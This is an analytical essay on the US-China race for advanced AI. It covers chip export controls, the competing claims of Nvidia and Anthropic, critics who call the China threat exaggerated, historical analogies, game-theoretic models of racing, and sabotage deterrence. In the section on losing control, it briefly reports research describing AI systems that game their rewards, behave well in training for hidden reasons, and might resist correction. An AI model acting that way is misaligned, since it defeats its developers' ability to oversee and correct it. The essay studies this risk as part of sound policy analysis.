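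The rule is also meant to curb smuggling through third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes the formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but no change to the policy on the H200.

BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This was a curious statement about BIS's own area of responsibility, and BIS made it while members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of lax enforcement.

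Congress was also investigating Nvidia. Huang had resigned in November after revelations about his private life, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that press reports have linked to possible diversion of chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. It also said it would support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026).

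The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang three days later (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that the AI race "is not simply about market share", in effect rejecting Sacks's definition of winning. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said in her opening statement that she wants to keep American chips from the Chinese military and to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home. She treats the Chinese threat as a reason for export controls but not for faster scaling.

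### Slower labs or stronger Chinese chipmakers

Chinese executives have said that the controls hurt. According to Anthropic, leaders of top Chinese labs worry that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind, and they blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that supplying controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact, and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. Anthropic chose these remarks to support its case. The executives also had their own motives, since a lab that trails its rivals would rather blame a shortage than its researchers, and a cloud company wants permission to buy the chips.

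The behaviour of Chinese companies is more convincing evidence that they lack good domestic alternatives to American chips. They have trained models in other countries, and smugglers have found buyers for billions of dollars' worth of servers. When legal imports briefly became possible, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But the smuggling and overseas training are also evidence that the controls leak, and nobody knows how far behind Chinese labs would be if they did not.

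Huang thinks the policy has backfired. He told CSIS that people had said China's AI industry would suffer without American chips, and that this "absolutely has not happened". He said China's semiconductor industry has been doubling every year while the rest of the world's grows by 20–30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. But Huang's figures cover all semiconductors. For AI chips, Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

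It is also unclear how much of China's growth in chipmaking is due to the controls. As Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national fund for chipmakers years before the controls began in October 2022, so it already wanted independence. But the controls may have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's, whatever subsidies Huawei receives. If it can't buy Nvidia's, it has to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei learns from the experience.

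Beijing's response to the H200 offer partly tests Nvidia's theory. If American restrictions were the main reason China was making its own chips, relaxing them should have reduced the pressure to do so. Instead, Beijing left hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong, even though Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power. Nvidia cannot keep China on American technology if the Chinese government limits how much of it companies may buy. Huang might reply that Beijing became cautious because Washington banned the H20 in 2025 and then allowed it again within three months. That is plausible, but it implies that more sales would not undo the damage.

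The episode is awkward for Anthropic too. If access to American chips is as decisive as its paper suggests, Beijing made a serious mistake by turning them away. Perhaps it did, or perhaps it thinks independence is worth a few years of slower progress. Either way, Beijing caused some of the shortage that Chinese labs faced in late 2026.

Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree about how American sales to China would affect Huawei's exports. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese firms equip data centres abroad with older Chinese chips, which they can spare only because American chips meet demand at home. Huang expects Huawei to take over foreign markets because it has the Chinese market to itself. The answer depends on what is holding Huawei back. If it cannot make enough chips, each Nvidia chip sold in China frees a Huawei chip for export. But if it lacks customers and software, Nvidia's absence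 from China helps it get both. The shortages that Chinese executives describe suggest that production is the limit for now, which supports Anthropic's view. Huang's worry applies later, when Chinese factories can make enough chips and Chinese programmers no longer use Nvidia's CUDA software.

Export controls probably slow Chinese labs today, and they may also give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Anthropic can accept that tradeoff because it expects AI to transform the world by 2028. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, has more reason to fear a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

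### What each side stands to gain

Warren accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Nvidia has a direct interest in selling to China, which Huang called the second-largest technology market in the world and impossible to replace. But its licensed sales there are small so far. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, they came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion, which had grown 103% from a year earlier. Nvidia therefore has much to gain if China opens up, but it can hardly claim to need Chinese customers to pay for its research today. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, which generally profits when technology companies can sell more freely.

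Anthropic gains from restriction in several ways. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and chip controls make those models harder to improve. Action against distillation would protect its main product from copying. It also needs enormous amounts of compute while AI chips and the memory inside them are scarce, so it benefits if Chinese companies can't bid for them. The paper's last recommendation is for the government to promote exports of American AI, which Anthropic sells.

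These interests do not show that either company is wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with its account of the facts. At CSIS in 2025, Huang mocked the idea that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's chips. He said that an AI system weighs two tons and that a smuggler would need enough of them to fill a football field. "I really would love to see it," he said. Exactly a year later, on 3 December 2026, Huang was under oath when Scott asked him about smuggling. According to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang said he believed, with regret, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

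## The case that the threat is exaggerated

Nvidia and Anthropic cite the Chinese threat to argue for opposite policies, and each policy suits the company that proposes it. Some researchers and journalists argue that commercial interests have also shaped how the threat itself is described. In their view, the people who warn most loudly that China is racing towards AGI usually have something to sell, and they have misread what China is doing.

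In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, examined the story that China is racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He concluded that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which quotes his conclusion, adds that AI development does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

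The fiction he describes is only that China is racing to build superintelligence. China could have excellent AI companies, generous subsidies and a plan to lead the world industry without being in that race. His criticism therefore weakens the military argument for scaling faster much more than the economic one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the military argument, in which a lead in AI compounds until it becomes military supremacy. In a passage the paper quotes, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. He and Aschenbrenner thus disagree less about what superintelligence might do than about whether China is racing to build it.

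The doctrine appeals to investors as well as generals. Amadori and colleagues also cite an Anthropic pitch deck, which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Believing this gives officials a reason to fear China and investors a reason to buy shares in Anthropic.

### How the critics did their research

Ó hÉigeartaigh continued this work in *When the Chips are Down* (2026), written with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth author, who used the same research in Transformer's history of the race argument. The article compares what companies said about China with what they wanted from government at the time. Its evidence includes newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, contracts, donations and interviews with specialists on Chinese policy.

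Such research can show that an executive brought up China when it was useful. It is much weaker evidence of motive, and Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also mainly covers people who had something to gain. Measuring how much that mattered would require checking whether people who knew as much about AI but had no stake in it were less worried.

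The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had covered some of the same topics in 2023, using public statements, lobbying papers and press investigations. It cites a page of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a news photographer captured. If senators suggested breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The institute also describes a 2021 letter in which 12 former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China. Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to technology companies.

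The AI Now Institute also checked some of the claims against Chinese policy, which tells us more than the speakers' connections do. Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg said in 2019 that China would not break up its own technology giants. Beijing did not break them up, but it soon began to enforce antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. American lobbyists also said Chinese companies had unlimited access to personal data, although China was passing data protection laws. These findings show that American companies exaggerated how freely their Chinese rivals could operate, but not that those rivals were weak. Some analysts thought Beijing was using antitrust law to make companies follow its industrial policy, which would make them more state-directed than before.

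In 2025 the AI Now Institute described an "AI arms race 2.0", in which companies used competition with China to argue for subsidies and government investment as well as lighter regulation. They were also moving into defence. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google ended its long-standing ban on AI for weapons in February 2025.

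The 2025 report also includes facts that are hard to explain if the threat is only a sales pitch. Export controls closed a huge market to American chip companies, and Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy about them. If the industry invented the Chinese threat to enrich itself, it did so at great cost to its most valuable supplier. It seems more likely that companies took up a fear already common in Washington and each used the parts that suited it.

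Ó hÉigeartaigh once gave more weight to the developments behind the rhetoric. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, warned about the rhetoric of a race but added that it reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitious goals for global leadership. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, which he later wrote with Heeks, reviewed the academic and policy literature and collected many challenges to the comparison with the Cold War. The review is a guide to what critics think, but most of those critics rely on the same few Chinese plans and American speeches.

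### What Sam Altman told intelligence officials

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a profile of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* It reported that Altman first warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" in the summer of 2017 and asked for billions of dollars to keep pace. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

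Altman repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one of them, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One official who had investigated told The New Yorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch," a remark also reported in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* (Landymore).

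Altman replied that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way", according to thezvi. This is a weak denial, since it would be true even if he had said something very similar. He later called the profile "incendiary" in a statement about an attack on his home, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

OpenAI did firmly deny another story in the profile, about what employees called the "countries plan". Also in 2017, Page Hedley, a policy adviser, suggested ways for OpenAI to avoid starting an international arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed instead that the company make money by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war that included China and Russia. Jack Clark, then the policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in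 which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between countries, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Brockman has said he was not serious. The New Yorker based its version on documents from the time and on former employees, one of whom, Clark, now works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

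If OpenAI's leaders did consider selling their technology to China, it is hard to believe they thought a Chinese AGI project threatened the free world. But it was Brockman who proposed the sale and Altman who told officials there was such a threat, and the two may have disagreed.

The evidence about the intelligence meetings has limits too. The official who described a sales pitch spoke anonymously, almost nine years later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* notes that some of the profile's most explosive claims are allegations by former insiders that no court or regulator has tested. China's State Council also published its AI development plan that July, so Altman may have heard about something real and exaggerated it. But he was asking for billions of dollars in public money, so it was up to him to show that the project existed.

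This episode is a strong reason to doubt Altman's word, but it is very weak evidence about China in 2026, because a claim that was false in 2017 could have become true since, whatever his reason for making it.

### Contracts, funds and government jobs

Altman asked the government for money directly. Other speakers stood to gain from military contracts, or from investments that rise in value when America builds more data centres. The Intercept (2019) noticed this pattern in the defence industry when Palmer Luckey, founder of the surveillance and weapons company Anduril, called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. Peter Thiel, who had invested in Anduril, made a similar argument. The table lists more examples from Transformer.

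| Speaker | Warning | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI | China spends three times as much as America on AI | A $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | The free world's survival is at stake | A hedge fund of over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres |
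| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | The greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance | A venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence |

Palantir and Scale AI benefited from larger military budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after both companies had pushed for an increase. Their contracts gave Karp and Wang a reason to exaggerate the threat, but do not show whether they did. Both men may well have believed what they said, since people who think China is a military threat are more likely to start or join a defence company.

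Aschenbrenner started a fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund makes money if Americans build data centres and power plants, whether or not China is close behind. Since people who risk money on a forecast usually believe it, the fund is good evidence that he believes in the building boom, but it is poor evidence of his views on China.

Several people with such interests have also worked in government or have close ties to it. Transformer reports that David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Musk's AI company. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Altman and Karp each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

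Officials with this background are likely to hear a lot about China from people they know and trust, so the idea of a race can spread in Washington without anyone lying. It can also look better supported than it is, for example if three officials have all heard the same claim from the same investor.

The critics have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded some of the research centres that influenced President Biden's chip controls. The AI Now Institute wants stronger regulation of technology companies, and showing that the Chinese threat is exaggerated would remove one of the main arguments against it.

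### Soviet missiles and Japanese computers

Sceptics can point out that Americans have overestimated a rival's technology before, in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted even more, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

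By September 1961 the agencies had photographs from spy satellites and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now put the real number at four, fewer than America had.

The forecasters had calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, without knowing how many they were making. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates than the Army or the Navy. But many people who believed in the missile gap had nothing to gain from it. They had little information and a good reason to fear the worst, which can be enough to cause a large error.

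The case of Japan is closer to AI. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason logically, understand ordinary language and use many processors at once. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take over the computer industry. Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold the kind of AI software the book emphasized.

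Japan spent more than $400 million on the project. Its engineers built working parallel computers and wrote a lot of software for them, but ordinary computers were improving so fast that Japanese companies had little use for the parallel ones. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

In 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project, the Pentagon's research agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative. It spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years, more than the Japanese project cost. The agency promised self-driving military vehicles and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. The initiative did not produce machines that could think, but it funded useful research on parallel computers and autonomous driving.

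Congress also passed the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture before finding that it breaks antitrust law. A venture that registers with the government can be sued only for actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. The law is still in force more than 30 years after the Japanese project ended. Exaggerated threats can lead to reasonable laws, but they can also lead to bad ones that Congress never repeals.

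The pessimists were right, however, that Japan was a serious competitor, even though they feared the wrong projects. While Americans worried about Japan's thinking computers, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, and Intel gave up making its main type of memory chip in 1985. The same could happen with China if Americans concentrate on a secret AGI programme while Chinese companies sell the world cheaper models.

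### Rivals that came early or overtook

Underestimating a rival can also be dangerous. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build an atomic bomb. The CIA's best guess was mid-1953, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, before the government had confirmed the test, the CIA repeated its forecast.

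Soviet spies had helped by supplying the American design. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who supervised the Manhattan Project from Washington, had made a much better forecast without knowing about the spies. In 1944 they told the secretary of war that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. They too were promoting a policy, the international exchange of scientific information, but they weren't selling a product.

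China's success in solar panels is a more recent example. Japanese and German companies led the industry in the mid-2000s. By 2021 China had more than 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity at every main stage of production, according to the International Energy Agency. China also made over 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024. China's BYD sold about 2.26 million battery-electric cars in 2025, while Tesla delivered about 1.64 million. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that Chinese government support for electric vehicles totaled about $230 billion between 2009 and 2023.

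Elon Musk laughed at BYD in a 2011 television interview and asked whether the interviewer had seen its car. As head of Tesla, he had an interest in making a competitor look weak. Commercial motives can lead people to exaggerate a foreign threat when they are asking for government help and to understate it when they are talking to their own investors.

Five cases are too few to show how often such warnings come true, particularly since historians write more about spectacular mistakes than about forecasts that were roughly right. The cases do suggest that a warning's accuracy depends on how much outsiders can see. Both the missile gap and the estimates of the Soviet bomb were guesses about secret programmes, and they erred in opposite directions. With solar panels and electric cars, anyone could count the factories and buy the products.

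Chinese AI today is more like the solar industry than like Soviet missiles, in that outside researchers can download DeepSeek's models and test them. They could not test a missile in Siberia, and they cannot inspect a secret Chinese government project, if there is one. Claims that Chinese companies are close competitors are therefore much easier to check than claims that Beijing is racing for superintelligence, and they deserve more confidence when tests support them.

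### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

Believers in the threat reply that a claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it. In 2011 the American branch of SolarWorld, a German solar manufacturer, complained to the US government that Chinese competitors were receiving illegal subsidies and selling panels below a fair price. SolarWorld wanted tariffs on its rivals, so it had a strong interest in the outcome, but the Commerce Department investigated and found both subsidies and unfair pricing. China's share of the industry kept growing even after the tariffs, and SolarWorld's parent company became insolvent in 2017.

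The reply is correct, and listing Altman's or Wang's investments does not refute their claims about China. But the investments do affect how far to take their word. A speaker's worry is some evidence of a threat when the speaker has no stake, but if the speaker would say the same thing whether or not the threat was real, listeners have to look at whatever evidence the speaker provides.

SolarWorld gave investigators something specific to check, which Altman did not do in 2017. Wang's figures are more specific than Altman's claim but less specific than SolarWorld's. He told Congress that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and later wrote to Trump that the Chinese government spent about ten times as much on putting AI to use. Both figures could be true because they measure different things, but a listener would need to know what each total includes before concluding who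 is ahead.

Another test is whether the proposed remedy would address the threat. A company that fears Chinese spies should want to spend money on its own security, even if that delays its products. Transformer points out that OpenAI's March 2025 letter mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal. Some of those proposals are sensible, but if a company cites the same danger to justify everything it already wanted, that danger is probably not its main motive.

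Sincere people also tend to give the same warning to different audiences. According to Kanchwala, Altman emphasised competition between nations to government officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety. A person can believe both, but the officials also needed to hear about the dangers of a race. In 2016, Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. Two years later, he told senators that Chinese companies were a strategic threat.

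The strongest sign that people are sincere is that they say things that hurt their own side. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed a president who had just campaigned on it. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace shows some of the same sincerity, since a company preparing to sell shares would normally promise investors the fastest possible growth. But Amodei wanted Anthropic's competitors to slow down as well, which would have limited the harm to Anthropic.

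The sceptics' central claim, that China is not racing for superintelligence, has to pass similar tests and could stop being true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. If that happens, the people who spoke of a Chinese AGI project in 2017 will look far-sighted, even though officials who checked at the time found no sign of one.

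## The case that racing increases the danger

Some scholars think that racing China to AGI would make the United States less safe, even if China is a determined rival. They argue that a race would give Beijing reasons to race too, or even to attack, and would leave everyone less time to make powerful AI safe.

### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which states can endanger themselves by trying to be safe. When one state arms for its own protection, its neighbours cannot tell whether it plans to attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. The first state now faces stronger rivals, and both sides may start to think that striking soon is better than waiting. This can lead to war between states that both wanted peace.

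*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for the research organisation RAND, contains differing views on what the security dilemma means for AI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the dilemma is harder to escape with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a government can count a rival's missiles but can't measure the progress inside its companies' code and data. A new American data centre might train models for hospitals or for hunting Chinese submarines. Beijing may see it as a bid for domination and spend more on its own programme, which American companies can then cite as a reason to build another data centre.

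The dilemma is worst when both sides believe that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains such an advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gains it, and that some other country is racing or probably will. Anyone who accepts all four has reason to take large risks to come first. But Chinese officials could accept them too. They would then see an American project close to success as a threat to China's survival, and would have reason to stop it by force.

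### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, describes three dangers of a race. One is that China might overtake the United States. American speed could help it do so, because AI companies cannot yet keep foreign spies from stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop a priority operation by a well-resourced state. A country that can steal each new model never falls far behind, and the two suspect that a decisive advantage would require a lead of many steps. A company could improve its security and scale anyway, but good security takes time, and a race leaves little time for it.

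The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty, because nobody can reliably measure AI's military value and two countries could start a war that each expected to win. Automation would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Some analysts also fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks decoys and other countermeasures would prevent this. Even if he is right, a government that feared such a strike might be quicker to fire. Another source of danger is that Taiwan, which China claims, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

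Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a seemingly harmless computing project. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The danger therefore grows as governments take superintelligence more seriously, which advocates of racing urge them to do.

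Rendall and colleagues worry most about losing control of the AI itself. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, but the systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system can also behave well in training for reasons its developers do not know. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more power and is not switched off, so a very capable one with the wrong goal might resist correction. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

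Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so slower development would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and those tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

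Some evidence suggests that competition is already weakening safety practices. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, notes that the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say the company may relax its safeguards if others do. Outside testers used to get months to test some new models, but by 2025 they typically got days or weeks. Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain part of the change.

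Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10% if the alternative were losing to an enemy. They compare this with the first atomic test, which scientists worried might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

### Trading safety rules for speed

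People who cite competition with China as a reason to scale AI faster usually want fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who teaches at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to gain security through AI dominance. Abiri thinks it fails because leads in AI last only months, good rules often help innovation, and unregulated AI makes every country easier to attack. Abiri expects this last danger to grow over time, from propaganda and cyberattacks to biological weapons and finally to AGI that nobody can control.

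The argument about short leads is persuasive but limited. A country that repeals a law to gain a lead of a few months may soon lose the lead and still be without the law. But if AI capabilities spread that fast, American rules alone will not stop others from acquiring dangerous ones. The rules can still make American models safer, which matters a great deal if those models are the most capable.

Abiri's claim about innovation is weaker. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and some companies say good governance speeds up their work. But Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD, and BYD benefited from enormous Chinese subsidies for electric cars. The effect of regulation on innovation must depend on the particular rule.

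### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the temptation to skimp on safety among teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

- There are n teams. Chance gives each one a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
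- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

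In the first version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This can happen because a lab can know its budget exactly without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d. The gain, des/μ, equals the loss, d/n, when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions.

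If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e. When e = 1, this is because the second team can always drop its precautions entirely, so the leader can take only as many precautions as will still keep it in front.

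Suppose e = 1, μ = 2, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no danger. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses s = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

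These teams happen to be closely matched. Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. With public information and μ at least as large as e, the result is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). For the two teams this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The table gives the average chance of disaster for this race and two variations on it, all with μ = 2.

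| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable each team is raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, sees itself as an average competitor and has a good chance of winning safely. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must hurry. When enmity between teams is low and precautions slow them down a lot, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, but knowing neither is never more dangerous. AI companies now publish their models' test scores, so they are closer to knowing everyone's capabilities than researchers were in 2013.

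Rhetoric matters in this model because a speaker who says that the free world's survival depends on beating China is in effect telling Americans that e is close to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how sharing the prize could lower e. If the winner had to give half its profits to causes that both teams valued as much as their own success, two teams with e = 1 would behave as if e were 0.5, and the average risk with public information would fall from 42% to 23%.

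The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, whereas some real precautions barely slow development or make a product better. The first team to succeed gets all the benefit, and a disaster hurts every team equally. Teams choose their level of safety once, and no regulator or agreement restrains them. Luck determines each team's capability, so the model cannot show what happens when a country tries to increase its capability by building data centres.

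Newer models of the race leave more room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, and when the danger is moderate, racing and pacing can both be equilibria. More danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

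*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simpler game in which players are always safe or always unsafe. When the risk of disaster is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between those figures either outcome can last. The thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but rational players might accept nearly even odds of disaster.

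RAND has modelled the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by accelerating, though both would prefer that neither did. It concluded that the race will continue until countries have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

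### Sabotage

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war. Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that warns against trying to win that war outright. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if an American project came close to building superintelligence, China would try to sabotage it, fearing that the Americans would use the system to dominate everyone or would lose control of it. Chinese spies or hackers might first spoil training runs in secret. If that failed, China could turn to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains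 nuclear powers, and say that it already exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the Manhattan Project that the USCC proposed. Satellites would easily find its desert compound, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Governments have considered preventive attacks before, as when the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres and build those centres far from cities. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that China had stopped. They do not oppose competition as such, since they want more chip factories in America.

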